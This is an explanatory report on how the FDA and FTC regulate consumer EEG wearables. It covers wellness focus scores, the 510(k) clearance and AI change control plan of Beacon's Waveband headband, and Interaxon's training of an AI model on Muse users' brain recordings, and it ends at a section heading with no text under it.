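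The answer makes little difference for most of the conditions, because earbuds that only promise better focus meet them either way. The exception is the sixth, which requires validation of values that mimic clinical ones. No clinic uses a 100-point focus scale, Neurable's or anyone else's, so the maker of a focus score has no such value to validate. Sleep clinics do use sleep stages. Yet in the FDA's own example of a wristband that reports hours slept, sleep quality, pulse and blood pressure, the FDA asks for validation only of the blood pressure values. A maker that invents its own scale therefore faces a lighter requirement than one that reports a measure doctors already know.

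Officials said at the town hall that even where validation is necessary, the policy has no specific requirements for it. A company can test the product itself or publish results in a journal, and the FDA may ask for a summary if the results are not public. The guidance gives no accuracy figure that a maker could use to judge whether the modest accuracy of in-ear sleep staging is enough.

### Four claims for the same earbuds

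Suppose the maker of the example earbuds tries four different slogans and changes nothing else.

| Claim on the box | Wellness intent? | Low risk? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Supports focus" | Yes | Yes | Within the wellness policy |
| "Manages stress" | Yes | Yes | Within the wellness policy |
| "Detects ADHD" | No, this is diagnosis | Same hardware, but this cannot rescue the claim | Medical device |
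| "Treats insomnia" | No, this is treatment | Same hardware, but this cannot rescue the claim | Medical device |

"Supports focus" is the easiest case, because the FDA lists improved concentration as a wellness claim.

The FDA's list also allows the claim "manages stress", but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder is a medical claim. The guidance does include an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise and "may help living well with anxiety". Cooley's lawyers could not see how such a claim fits with the ban on naming diseases. FDA officials answered at the town hall that wellness products whose claims refer to diseases do not perform non-invasive sensing. If so, the earbuds cannot use the anxiety wording, because they do perform sensing. The answer seems inconsistent with another of the FDA's examples, a product that tracks sleep patterns and may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes,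 unless users are supposed to enter their sleep times themselves.

If the maker claims that the earbuds detect ADHD (attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder), they become a diagnostic product. Federal regulations already have a category for devices that interpret a patient's EEG for signs of a neuropsychiatric condition. These devices are available only on prescription and must include safeguards against use as a stand-alone diagnosis. The maker must report from clinical tests how many ill and healthy people the device classifies correctly, and its positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are right. In the epilepsy example, that share was only 8%. Earbuds sold in shops for customers to test themselves for ADHD would not fit this category, so the maker would probably need to use the FDA's De Novo process for novel devices of moderate risk.

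A claim that a device "treats insomnia" falls outside the general wellness policy because insomnia is a medical condition. Tracking sleep and promoting good sleep habits are wellness purposes, so the maker could sell the same sleep feature with a milder claim. To keep the treatment claim, it would need the FDA's permission, perhaps through 510(k) clearance, which requires proof that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already lawfully on sale.

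### The duties that fall away

For products marketed with the first two slogans, the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements of device law. The maker need not register with the agency, list the product or notify the agency before the first sale. The FDA also does not intend to enforce its device labelling rules, the duty to report injuries and malfunctions, or the quality system regulation, which governs how a company designs and manufactures a device. Officials confirmed that the agency will not examine cybersecurity either.

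A product that is not a device may come under the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which would be the natural authority if a battery burned someone's ear. It is less clear which regulator would handle a bad software update. If an update made every focus score meaningless, no regulator would be certain to learn of it. The FDA warns that a product's inclusion under the policy does not mean that anyone has shown it to be safe or effective.

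Neither test covers data use. The FDA asks about claims and about the safety of users and other people, and its examples of risk are burns, infection and radiation. The example earbuds would remain a low-risk wellness product whether their maker kept every recording for decades, trained models on the recordings, sold them, or processed them only on the phone and deleted them each night. When asked about data sharing, FDA officials said that privacy rules administered by other agencies may apply. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* also reminds makers that their privacy and security obligations continue.

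### The case for the policy

The statutory definition is wide enough to include exercise equipment, so the FDA can hardly avoid having some policy of this kind. A dry electrode that only records is about as dangerous as an ordinary earphone, and fully reviewing every such product would take staff time away from examining implants. In Pratt's *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (2026), the oncologist Jorge Nieva says, "We don't need the federal government to be regulating fitness trackers". Thomas Kingsley, another physician in the article, thinks the revision mostly brings the written policy into line with how the FDA was already treating these products.

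Review is also expensive for companies. The Centre for Future Generations describes a firm that wanted medical certification for a wearable but had little money for clinical trials and no guarantee that European insurers would pay for the product, so its possible contribution to healthcare was lost for financial rather than technical reasons. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) adds that riskier products still go through review, including a contraception app and a glucose monitor. These examples are good evidence against the fear that anything can now pass as wellness, but they do not address physically harmless products that give wrong information.

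### Objections

The FDA published the revision as final guidance without first inviting public comment. Cooley's lawyers welcome the policy's direction but complain that the agency skipped a step it would typically take and left inconsistencies that comments might have caught. People can still submit comments, but Covington notes that the FDA may not act on them until it next revises the document. The omission may have mattered for brain-sensing products, because neuroscientists or privacy specialists could have asked whether EEG belongs with blood pressure and pulse, and the FDA would have had a reason to answer.

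The Congressional Research Service notes that the guidance also does not specifically address AI-enabled products, so developers cannot always tell when AI analysis of wearable data falls under the policy. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026), but a focus score sold for wellness is not generative AI, and the FDA does not treat it as a medical device.

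A second group of critics thinks the FDA defines risk too narrowly. In its example of a workout tracker, the agency concedes that inaccuracy is a risk, then sets it aside because the manufacturer makes no disease claims. Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues (2026) object in *General Wellness or Medical Device?* that the guidance omits informational and behavioural risks and sets no minimum standard for validation. They fear a two-tier system in which consumer readings look clinical but are of little use to clinics. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, compares wellness products to dietary supplements, whose makers have been able since 1994 to advertise better memory without the evidence a drug would need. As Henry reports in *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*, Whyte wants the FDA to consider what a product does in practice as well as what its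 maker claims. Products that give individual physiological insights or algorithmic assessments, including focus scores, would face higher expectations of validation and openness, while the rules for step counters might not change.

Whyte's proposal would improve the score on the screen, but it would not necessarily affect what a company does with the recording used to calculate it. The Centre for Future Generations describes a company, based on a real case, that sells a meditation device whose EEG data can also be analysed for traits related to ADHD. By claiming less than the data can show, the company stays in the consumer market, where data protections are weaker, and gathers evidence for a possible medical product. Such strategic underclaiming is legal. The maker of the example earbuds could do the same under the slogan "supports focus". The FDA's conditions apply to claims, functions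 and outputs, so they do not cover an experimental ADHD model on the company's servers until a customer sees its results.

The practice is reasonable in some respects, since a company without good evidence that it can detect ADHD should not claim that it can, and regulators want companies to collect evidence before making medical claims. Classifying products by what their data could reveal would also be difficult, because a better model could turn earbuds into a medical device without any change to the earbuds themselves. But companies that follow this practice treat customers as research participants without giving them the usual protections. If a company later applies for permission to sell an ADHD test, the FDA will examine the test, but the company will already have collected the recordings, and the wellness policy did not require it to tell customers what the recordings were for.

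## FDA clearance by comparison with an older device: the Waveband headband

A company that wants to sell a brain-sensing headband with a medical claim usually needs 510(k) clearance. Section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the maker to notify the FDA at least 90 days before sales begin. The maker must show that the headband is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. Beacon Biosignals, a Boston company, took this route with the Waveband, formerly called Dreem 3S, according to *Beacon Biosignals*, a profile by the medical technology consortium MTEC.

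The Waveband resembles consumer headbands. It has dry electrodes, people wear it in bed at home, and it sends the recording to Beacon's servers for a neural network to score. But Beacon offers it to doctors as an aid to diagnosis, so the company had to give the FDA evidence that the device works.

### How the FDA compares two devices

US law puts a new device in class III, the highest risk class, unless its maker can show equivalence or the FDA reclassifies it. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, for which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without leaning on another product. A device that the FDA finds equivalent joins the predicate's class instead. In its 2014 guidance on substantial equivalence, the FDA describes a comparison that goes roughly as follows:

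1. The maker names a predicate. This can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, when Congress enacted the medical device law, a device that the FDA has since moved to a lower class, or a device that itself went through 510(k) clearance.
2. The FDA checks that both devices have the same intended use. A different disease or patient group does not always make the use new. It does if the difference could affect safety or effectiveness in a way that a comparison with the predicate cannot settle.
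3. The FDA compares the technology. If it is the same, the devices are equivalent. If the materials, design, energy source or other features differ significantly, the FDA asks whether this raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device that raises different questions fails.
4. If the technology differs but the questions are the same, the maker must show that its device is as safe and effective as one lawfully on sale, with clinical data if necessary.

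The FDA relies partly on its earlier finding about the older device, called the predicate, for the features the two devices share. The more the new device differs from the predicate, the more new evidence the FDA needs. Congress has also told the agency to request only the minimum information it needs to decide.

A maker cannot take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another device with a different use. Otherwise, the maker of the example earbuds could combine the diagnostic purpose of a sleep clinic's equipment with in-ear electrodes from a device with another purpose, and the FDA could learn little about the combination from either device's record.

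### The Waveband and the Nox Sleep System

The FDA cleared the Waveband on 18 August 2023 under the number K223539 (FDA, 2023). Its predicate was the Nox Sleep System from the Icelandic company Nox Medical, which the FDA had cleared in November 2019 (FDA, 2019). Both are class II electroencephalographs and share the product code OLZ, for software that automatically detects events in sleep recordings. The Waveband's other code, OLV, covers equipment for polysomnography, the overnight recording of brain activity together with signals such as breathing and muscle activity.

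The FDA cleared the Waveband only for assessing the sleep of adults aged 22 to 65, at home or in a clinic, with a doctor's prescription. Its software assigns each 30-second stretch of the night, or epoch, to a sleep stage. The Nox system has a broader purpose, helping to diagnose various sleep disorders, but Beacon argued that the intended uses were equivalent because doctors use both devices to help diagnose adults with disturbed sleep.

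The hardware differs more. The Nox recorder takes up to 26 channels from scalp electrodes, breathing belts, an airflow sensor, leg electrodes and a finger oxygen sensor. The Waveband has a motion sensor and six electrodes, which provide five EEG channels. In the public summary of its application, Beacon describes these sensors as a subset of the Nox recorder's and says the missing ones do not matter for sleep staging. The Nox system has no dry electrodes, so Beacon cited a third cleared device that has them, the Neuronaute. These comparisons do not show that five dry channels are enough to score a night's sleep, and Beacon relied on a clinical study for that.

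### How well the headband scores sleep

The study included 38 people with disturbed sleep, half of them women. Their ages ranged from 23 to 66, with an average of 36. They spent a night in a sleep laboratory, where the researchers compared the Waveband's output with that of a cleared polysomnography system. Experts scored the polysomnography by hand, and their consensus served as the correct answer for 36,447 epochs, or about 304 hours. The table gives the share of epochs in each stage that the software labelled as the experts did, alongside the figures from the predicate's clearance.

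| Stage according to experts | Waveband | Nox Sleep System |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| N1 (lightest sleep) | 55.2% | 9.8% |
| N2 (light sleep) | 83.7% | 87.0% |
| N3 (deep sleep) | 97.8% | 83.0% |
| REM (rapid eye movement) | 90.7% | 82.5% |

Across all epochs, agreement works out at about 86% for the Waveband and 77% for the Nox system. Nox Medical tested its system on different patients, using existing recordings from a national hospital, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two devices, but they do show how little a predicate may have had to achieve. Nox Medical wanted the automatic staging mainly to estimate total sleep time, and its pass mark was to recognise at least 60% of waking epochs. On N1, its software did worse than a random guess among five stages. Beacon's summary gives no pass mark, so a reader cannot tell what result would have counted as a failure.

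The Waveband correctly labelled 97.8% of deep sleep (N3) epochs, but it also labelled 11.7% of N2 epochs as deep sleep. N2 was by far the most common stage, with 17,534 epochs against 3,922 for N3. That adds about 2,050 wrong epochs to about 3,840 right ones, so roughly a third of what the headband called deep sleep was something else according to the experts. It would have reported about 78 minutes of deep sleep per participant, where the experts found 52. The Nox software's errors largely cancelled out, and its total for deep sleep was only about 3% too high. A doctor can calculate this because Beacon's full table of errors is public, but the maker of a wellness headband does not have to publish one.

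The study also took place in a laboratory, although the Waveband is meant for the home as well. Beacon separately tested whether people could use it at home, and had three reviewers judge the quality of its EEG. At least two of them found 96.6% of epochs per night good enough to score by hand. Neither test measured how accurate the automatic staging is in an ordinary bedroom. Even so, this evidence is much better than what exists for in-ear sensors. The maker of the example earbuds could not use Beacon's figures, because the Waveband's electrodes sit on the forehead and the back of the head.

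Brusco (2023) reported Beacon's statement that the clearance made its headband equivalent to laboratory polysomnography for assessing sleep stages. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's (AASM) notice *FDA authorizes Dreem 3S algorithm updates* goes further and calls the headband a clinically validated alternative to laboratory polysomnography. The FDA found that the Waveband is equivalent to the Nox system for the uses in its application. The Waveband doesn't record breathing or blood oxygen, so it cannot replace a full sleep study for someone who may have sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during the night.

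### What the review left out

In its clearance letter, the FDA reminded Beacon that a finding of equivalence does not mean the agency has found that the device complies with other federal laws. Beacon's summary covers electrical safety, materials that touch the skin, usability and sleep staging. It does not mention privacy, how long Beacon keeps recordings or what else Beacon may do with them, and it gives no information about the people whose recordings were used to train the neural network. The FDA may have seen more in the confidential file, which patients and their doctors cannot check.

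Drug companies and researchers have used Beacon's headband in more than 40 clinical trials, on conditions including depression, schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease, according to MIT News' *Beacon Biosignals is mapping the brain during sleep*. Beacon is using what it learns from each deployment to build a foundation model of the brain. It has also bought a company that tests more than 100,000 patients a year for sleep apnea at home. Its chief executive, Jake Donoghue, describes a patient who is screened for apnea and develops Parkinson's years later, making the old recording "a window into the disease before symptoms emerged".

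This could be very valuable medically, since doctors now recognise such diseases late. People who join a clinical trial normally sign a consent form. But an apnea patient who wants to know why she is tired has not obviously agreed to help build a model of brain disease, and the FDA had no reason to ask about her consent in the 510(k) review. As with wellness products, the FDA would review only a diagnostic product that Beacon built on the model and wanted to sell.

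### Changing the AI model after clearance

A maker normally needs a new clearance for a major change in intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a neural network can easily affect either, so a company that retrained its model several times a year would spend much of its time applying for clearance. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the device law, which lets the FDA authorise planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

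The FDA's current guidance on AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that such a plan describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, test and install them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance covers updates that people carry out and software that keeps learning automatically. It applies to 510(k) clearance, premarket approval and the De Novo route for novel devices.

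The FDA cleared Beacon's plan on 22 November 2024 (FDA, 2024). The predicate was the Waveband itself, and Beacon submitted no new tests because the headband had not yet changed. Under the plan, Beacon may adjust how the software filters the signal and how it converts the network's probabilities into sleep stages. Beacon may also retrain the network on new recordings or replace its architecture within limits on size and type. The summary does not specify those limits, so it is unclear whether Beacon could use a foundation model to score sleep.

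Before releasing an update, Beacon must repeat its software tests and clinical validation, using recordings that were not used to develop the new version. The update must be non-inferior to every earlier release. In a typical non-inferiority test, the company calculates a confidence interval for the new version's accuracy minus the old one's. The lower end of that interval must be above −*m*, where the margin *m* is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. Beacon based its margins on how much experts differ when they score the same night of sleep, which it estimated from 284 polysomnography recordings. The margins are not public.

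Comparing each update with all earlier versions prevents a slow decline. If *m* were two percentage points and each update were compared only with the version just before it, ten updates could lose almost 20 points in total. Under Beacon's rule, no update should fall more than two points below the best earlier version.

Beacon must tell clinical users about each new version and how it performs, but the public summary does not mention telling patients. The plan sets requirements for how well the retrained model must perform, but the summary does not specify where the recordings for retraining come from or describe any limits on whose recordings Beacon can use.

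The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that companies must carry out updates exactly as the plan specifies, and any change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests needs a new submission. Detecting Parkinson's would be outside Beacon's plan, which is limited to better sleep staging within the existing use. New products also need their own clearance. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that the agency cleared another Beacon product, Report Studio, on 25 August 2026, 90 days after receiving the application.

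### When a device needs the De Novo route

A maker whose data are not enough to prove equivalence can collect more and apply again, but more data will not help if no predicate exists, if the intended use is new, or if the technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. The device is then in class III by default, and the maker must either seek premarket approval or request De Novo classification. The De Novo route is for novel devices whose risks the FDA can control under the less strict rules of class I or II. The FDA judges such a device on its own evidence, and if it grants the request, later makers can name the device as their predicate.

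Suppose Beacon wanted to sell software that finds early signs of Parkinson's in a sleep recording. The Nox system would be a poor predicate, even though both products would analyse the same kind of EEG. An error in sleep staging may lead a doctor to misjudge a patient's night, but a false warning of Parkinson's could frighten a healthy person for years. A comparison with a sleep recorder would not show how often false warnings occur, or whether a correct early warning helps. Unless Beacon found a closer predicate, it would probably need the De Novo route. The first company to succeed would make the process easier for its competitors, including any that wanted to use different electrodes.

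### Cleared and wellness headbands compared

| | Cleared headband, such as the Waveband | Headband under the general wellness policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | Data showing equivalence, with a public summary | No FDA review; the maker must validate values that mimic clinical ones |
| Labelling | The cleared use, here assessing sleep on prescription | General claims about sleep, stress or focus, with no diagnosis |
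| Duties after sale | Registration, reports of injuries and malfunctions, a quality system, a unique device identifier | The FDA does not intend to enforce device duties |
| Changes to the AI model | New clearance for significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them | No FDA review while the product stays within the policy |
| Data protection | Outside the clearance, though medical privacy rules may apply | Outside the policy; general privacy and consumer law may apply |

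After sale, Beacon has to review, approve and document every design change, even one too small to need clearance, and its quality system must include procedures for correcting faults. Neurable sells the focus and fatigue readings that White describes as wellness features, so it can retrain the AI model behind them without showing the FDA that the new version is about as good as the old one, or better.

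The two routes differ least on data protection. FDA clearance alone does not make the federal confidentiality rules for medical records apply. When a clinic prescribes a headband, those rules usually bind the clinic and often the companies that process its records. A company cleared to sell a headband directly to customers without a prescription could still fall outside them.

### Whether equivalence carries old evidence forward

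Critics of the 510(k) route object that each device is cleared by comparison with an earlier one, so weak early evidence can support a long line of later products. The Waveband's chain of predicates includes the Nox system and, before it, the Somté PSG, a portable sleep recorder that the FDA cleared in 2008. Innolitics, which keeps an unofficial copy of the record, classes the Somté's evidence as bench testing only, although the maker, Compumedics, also mentioned a validation report by sleep specialists. One of the Somté's predicates was a 1997 Compumedics system that relied on two older machines, according to Innolitics' *SLEEP SYSTEM FOR CLINICS & RESEARCH*. The FDA classified the Somté as a breathing frequency monitor, although the Waveband does not measure breathing.

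The public summaries for the Waveband, the Nox system and the Somté contain no evidence that automatic scoring improves diagnosis or treatment. Small differences between devices can also add up along the chain of predicates. Beacon's change control plan guards against this by comparing each update with every earlier version, but a new device has to match only its predicate.

The usual reply is that review should be proportionate to risk. In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Shapiro (2014) defends the 510(k) route as the right approach for most medical devices. By his count, about 98% of the devices that need review before sale reach the market this way, and about 2% through premarket approval or its variant for rare conditions. Requiring full approval for every new low-risk sleep recorder would be very expensive. The FDA has also tried to make the evidence requirements more predictable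 by issuing draft guidance on when an application needs clinical data.

For sleep staging, the Waveband's clearance supports the defenders of clearance by comparison. The headband differed from its predicate in its electrodes and number of channels, and Beacon supplied a new study in which its figures were better than the predicate's for four of the five stages. The thin evidence from 2008 did little harm because the case for the headband did not depend on it.

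The defence is weaker for data use. The Nox software analyses recordings on a PC, while the Waveband sends raw EEG to the maker's servers. Beacon's comparison of the two devices lists weight, materials and battery life, but not where the recordings go. The FDA had little reason to want that information, since the server's location hardly affects whether the sleep stages are right, but where the recordings go matters a great deal to a patient whose recording may help train a model of brain disease.

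## Muse recordings used to train an AI model

In November 2026, *Science* reported that Interaxon had used roughly 50,000 hours of Muse customers' EEG recordings to train a brain foundation model without explicitly telling them. The year-long investigation, conducted with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, found that consumer neurotechnology companies hold tens of millions of hours of EEG, and that several were building brain foundation models without at first stating this explicitly in their privacy policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*.

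Interaxon confirmed the training, and its chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, told the reporters, "We agree users should be explicitly informed." The company then added a statement to its privacy policy that it uses de-identified data to train machine-learning models (Bradbury, 2026, *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*). It also said it had removed names, email addresses and other identifying details from the recordings before using them.

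The company advertised an AI platform for sleep and brain health in a June 2025 press release, which Hanley and colleagues cite. But few people who buy a headband read the maker's press releases, and customers who read the privacy policy would not have learned of the training.

Nobody has shown that the training harmed a customer. According to Tech Times UK, the investigation did not establish whether Interaxon's model can detect seizures or any other illness. Models of this kind can be useful. The start-up Piramidal and the Cleveland Clinic used more than four million hours of EEG to build a system that found 90% of seizures in a preliminary study, according to *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI* (許, 2026). Interaxon did not ask Muse owners whether they would contribute to something similar, though many might have agreed.

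Emotiv, another headset maker, had also trained a model on recordings from people who used its high-end equipment. After the investigation, it promised to train on de-identified neural data only if users opt in, 許 reports. This is a bigger concession than Interaxon's, because Emotiv will leave out customers who ignore the question, while Interaxon will include them unless it offers a separate choice and they find it.

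### Two reviews of company policies

*Science* also examined 57 companies that collect brain data. Bradbury reports that only six explicitly promised not to sell it, and that more than two-thirds allowed it to pass to a new owner if another company bought them. Companies that made no promise may still never sell the data. Eleven had a privacy policy only for visitors to their websites and four had no policy, so about a quarter of the companies had published nothing about the recordings themselves.

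*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), an earlier review for the advocacy group Neurorights Foundation, compared the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies with international data protection standards. It found that 29 of the companies had access to customers' brain data and set "no meaningful limitations to this access", as quoted in Truthout's *States pass neural privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices*. Almost all of them could share data with third parties. Genser told Science Friday that about 30 consumer brain-sensing products were on sale online, so the review probably covered most of the market at the time.

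The two reviews don't establish a trend because they selected companies and assessed their policies differently. The Neurorights Foundation chose companies whose products anyone could buy online and graded their documents against outside standards. The *Science* review covered companies that collect brain data, a broader category, and counted particular promises and omissions. A company could be among the 29 in the first review and the six in the second without having changed its policy, since a promise not to sell recordings doesn't limit what the company itself does with them.

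Counting policy clauses also shows only what companies choose to disclose. Before November 2026, Interaxon's policy did not mention AI training, so a researcher reading it could not have learned that the training had taken place. The reporters learned that by asking the company.

### Why HIPAA usually does not apply

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the best-known US medical privacy law, but whether it protects a piece of information depends on who holds it. Its privacy rule applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and healthcare providers that handle billing and similar transactions electronically. It also applies to their "business associates", companies that handle patient information for them. The rule usually doesn't cover a company that sells headbands directly to the public.

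If a sleep clinic lends the example earbuds to a patient, bills her insurer and has the maker store the recordings, HIPAA binds both the clinic and the maker. The maker may then use the recordings only as HIPAA and the maker's contract with the clinic allow. If the patient later buys her own pair, HIPAA does not cover the recordings from that pair, even though they go to the same servers.

HIPAA might not have prevented the training anyway. An organisation bound by HIPAA may de-identify patient information, and the privacy rule then no longer applies to that information. One way is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses, most dates and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. Removing only names and email addresses would not be enough. It is unsettled whether a brain recording is itself a biometric identifier, although classifiers can match recordings to the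 people they came from, at least in small groups.

Hanley and colleagues describe the general problem as protections that do not follow the data. Research ethics rules do not follow the data either, since they mainly bind institutions that receive federal research money or run studies for the FDA. A university would normally have to consult an ethics board before training a model on volunteers' EEG, but a company that uses its own money to train a model on its own customers' EEG usually does not.

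### Deception and unfairness under the FTC Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most of the economy. The law also applies to foreign companies whose conduct foreseeably harms people in the United States, so being based in Canada would not exempt Interaxon.

Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something important enough to affect their decisions. For Interaxon, the FTC would have to rely on an omission. It could argue that people who buy a headband to see their sleep reports don't expect the maker to use their recordings to build a general-purpose model, and that some would have bought a different product or refused to upload anything if they had known. Kumentas's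 statement would make it harder for Interaxon to argue that customers had no interest in knowing, though it is not an admission that the company broke the law.

The company's best defence would be any general wording about research or product improvement in its old policy. But in its 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, the FTC objected that Ring had trained algorithms on customers' videos while relying on similarly broad language about product improvement deep in its terms.

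A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Muse owners could hardly avoid a practice they did not know about. But it is hard to say what injury a person suffers when a company trains a model on her recording, keeps the model to itself and never makes a decision about her. The FTC would have a stronger unfairness case if the company sold the recordings, or if someone used the model to infer illnesses in identifiable customers.

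Interaxon's new policy wording leaves open whether the company may train AI models on older recordings. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for applying a revised privacy policy to information it had collected under the old one. By the same reasoning, people who slept in a Muse headband in 2023 have not given permission for AI training through a sentence added later, although that sentence does warn people who buy one in 2027.

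None of this prohibits training on brain recordings. If the maker of the example earbuds stated on the box that it trains AI on every customer's recordings, the FTC would have no deception claim, even if customers could not opt out.

### The Health Breach Notification Rule

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers some companies that HIPAA does not. The rule applies to companies that offer personal health records, which are electronic records of identifiable health information that can draw on several sources and are kept mainly for the individual. In 2024, the FTC amended the rule to clarify that it can cover health apps and connected devices, including those that track sleep or mental health. The rule would probably cover an app that combines brain recordings with data from the user's phone.

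Such a company must notify the FTC and the people affected if someone acquires their identifiable information without their authorisation. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the company has at most 60 days to notify them and the FTC, and it must also tell the news media if at least 500 of them live in the same state. The rule covers unauthorised sharing by the company itself as well as hacking. The FTC brought its first case under the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a drug discount company that had passed users' health information to advertising companies. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

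The rule probably does not apply to what Interaxon did. The company already had the recordings, so nobody outside it acquired anything. The FTC's commentary on the 2024 amendment somewhat supports the argument that an unauthorised secondary use can also be a breach, but a court might not accept it. The information must also be identifiable, and Interaxon would argue that it had removed the names. If the maker of the example earbuds sold recordings linked to customer accounts to an AI developer without permission, the case would be much more like GoodRx. Even then, the rule would require the company to tell people about the breach but would not require training to stop.

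### Why deleting a recording does not change the model

If a Muse owner asks Interaxon to delete all its recordings of her, the company can delete the files in minutes. The model trained on them will work exactly as before, because it does not look up the recordings when it runs. Their effect remains in the model's parameters, the millions of numbers adjusted during training.

Her influence would be easy to remove from a very simple model. Suppose the model is just the average relative alpha power of four customers, whose values are 0.40, 0.30, 0.50 and, for her, 0.60. The average is 0.45. To remove her value, the company multiplies 0.45 by four, subtracts 0.60 and divides by three. The result is 0.40, the same average it would have calculated without her data.

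A neural network has no such shortcut. At each training step, the software changes the parameters *θ* according to

*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) − *η* · *g*(*θ*(old), *x*),

where *x* is a recording, *g* is the direction in which the model's error on that recording rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. The next recording's *g* depends on parameters that *x* has already changed, as does every one after it. After many thousands of steps, her influence is mixed into everyone else's, and there is no separate amount to subtract.

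The reliable solution is to retrain the model without her recordings, which is expensive if customers leave every week. A company can reduce the cost by dividing customers into, say, ten groups, training a separate model on each and combining their outputs. When someone leaves, it then has to retrain only one of the ten. But the company must plan this before training, and each model is trained on less data. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model to weaken a recording's influence, but it is difficult to check how well they have worked.

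For most customers the practical difference would be small. Someone who contributed 100 hours supplied 0.2% of Interaxon's training data, and a model trained without her would probably perform about as well. Her absence would matter more if someone could use the model to learn something about her. Hanley and colleagues discuss membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a person's data were in the training set. Researchers have demonstrated it on neuroimaging models and EEG classifiers, but not yet on brain foundation models. Hanley and colleagues think that brain foundation models probably memorise some of their training data, but nobody knows how an attacker would extract it. An attacker might enter a fragment of someone's EEG and let the model complete it.

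### When the FTC has ordered companies to delete models

A regulator can order the company to delete the whole model, which avoids the problem of separating out one person's influence. The FTC first did this in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy data taken from Facebook profiles and any algorithms derived from that data.

The closest precedent for Interaxon is the 2021 case against Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. According to the FTC, the company extracted millions of faces from customers' photos and used them to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. It had told many users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. In the settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the photos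 and the models it had developed with them.

The FTC has since obtained similar orders against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without parental consent (2022), and against Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid (both 2023). Deletion takes away what the company wanted from the data, which a modest fine would not do. 許 reproduces a privacy company's post that quotes Interaxon as calling brain data "the most valuable part of the company". If that is right, losing the model would hurt Interaxon far more than rewriting a privacy policy did.

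Most of these orders came from settlements, which limits their value as precedents because courts have rarely had to decide how far the FTC's authority extends. The FTC also accused Everalbum of making specific false statements, whereas the complaint against Interaxon is mainly about what Interaxon left out. Deleting the model would not erase what the company had learned by building it, such as which designs work, and might not remove copies that other people already have.

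### What the senators asked for

Three Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, had raised the issue 18 months before the Interaxon story. In a U.S. Senate letter of April 2025, they told the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, that people who use such a device for medical or cognitive support should not find out later that their brain signals had trained an AI system. They asked the FTC to:

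- investigate neurotechnology companies under Section 5
- use Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand reports from companies without first accusing them of anything, to find out how they handle and share neural data
- explain how its existing privacy standards apply to neural data
- enforce the children's online privacy law for neural data
- begin writing a rule that limits secondary uses such as AI training and behavioural profiling
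- ensure that wellness, medical and research devices all meet basic disclosure standards, even for de-identified data.

A 6(b) inquiry might have been the most useful of these. The FTC could have asked every headband maker the question that *Science* eventually put to Interaxon, and the companies would have been legally required to answer. A new rule would take much longer, because Congress requires the FTC to follow an unusually slow procedure when it writes rules against unfair or deceptive practices.

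The senators wanted the FTC to reply within 30 days. It is unclear whether it did. Later in 2025, the senators announced the MIND Act, a bill that would direct the agency to study the subject, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data*.

The FTC has mostly had other priorities since then. A new one is data brokers that give foreign adversaries, such as China or Russia, access to Americans' sensitive data, although the agency had not brought a case under the relevant statute by April 2026, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). That statute probably would not cover a headband maker that sold its own customers' recordings, because it defines a data broker as a company that sells data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. A similar Justice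 Department rule on bulk data applies to all companies.

The FTC has become more selective in AI cases. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links the change to the Trump administration's wish to promote AI development. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the president's AI plan. It still pursues companies it accuses of lying. DLA Piper (2026) describes a case against CMG and other sellers of advertising services. The proposed orders would bar them from misrepresenting how they collect and use voice data or whether consumers have consented. A case about a headband maker's misleading privacy policy would fit this approach better than a general limit on AI training.

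### Whether the FTC's powers are enough

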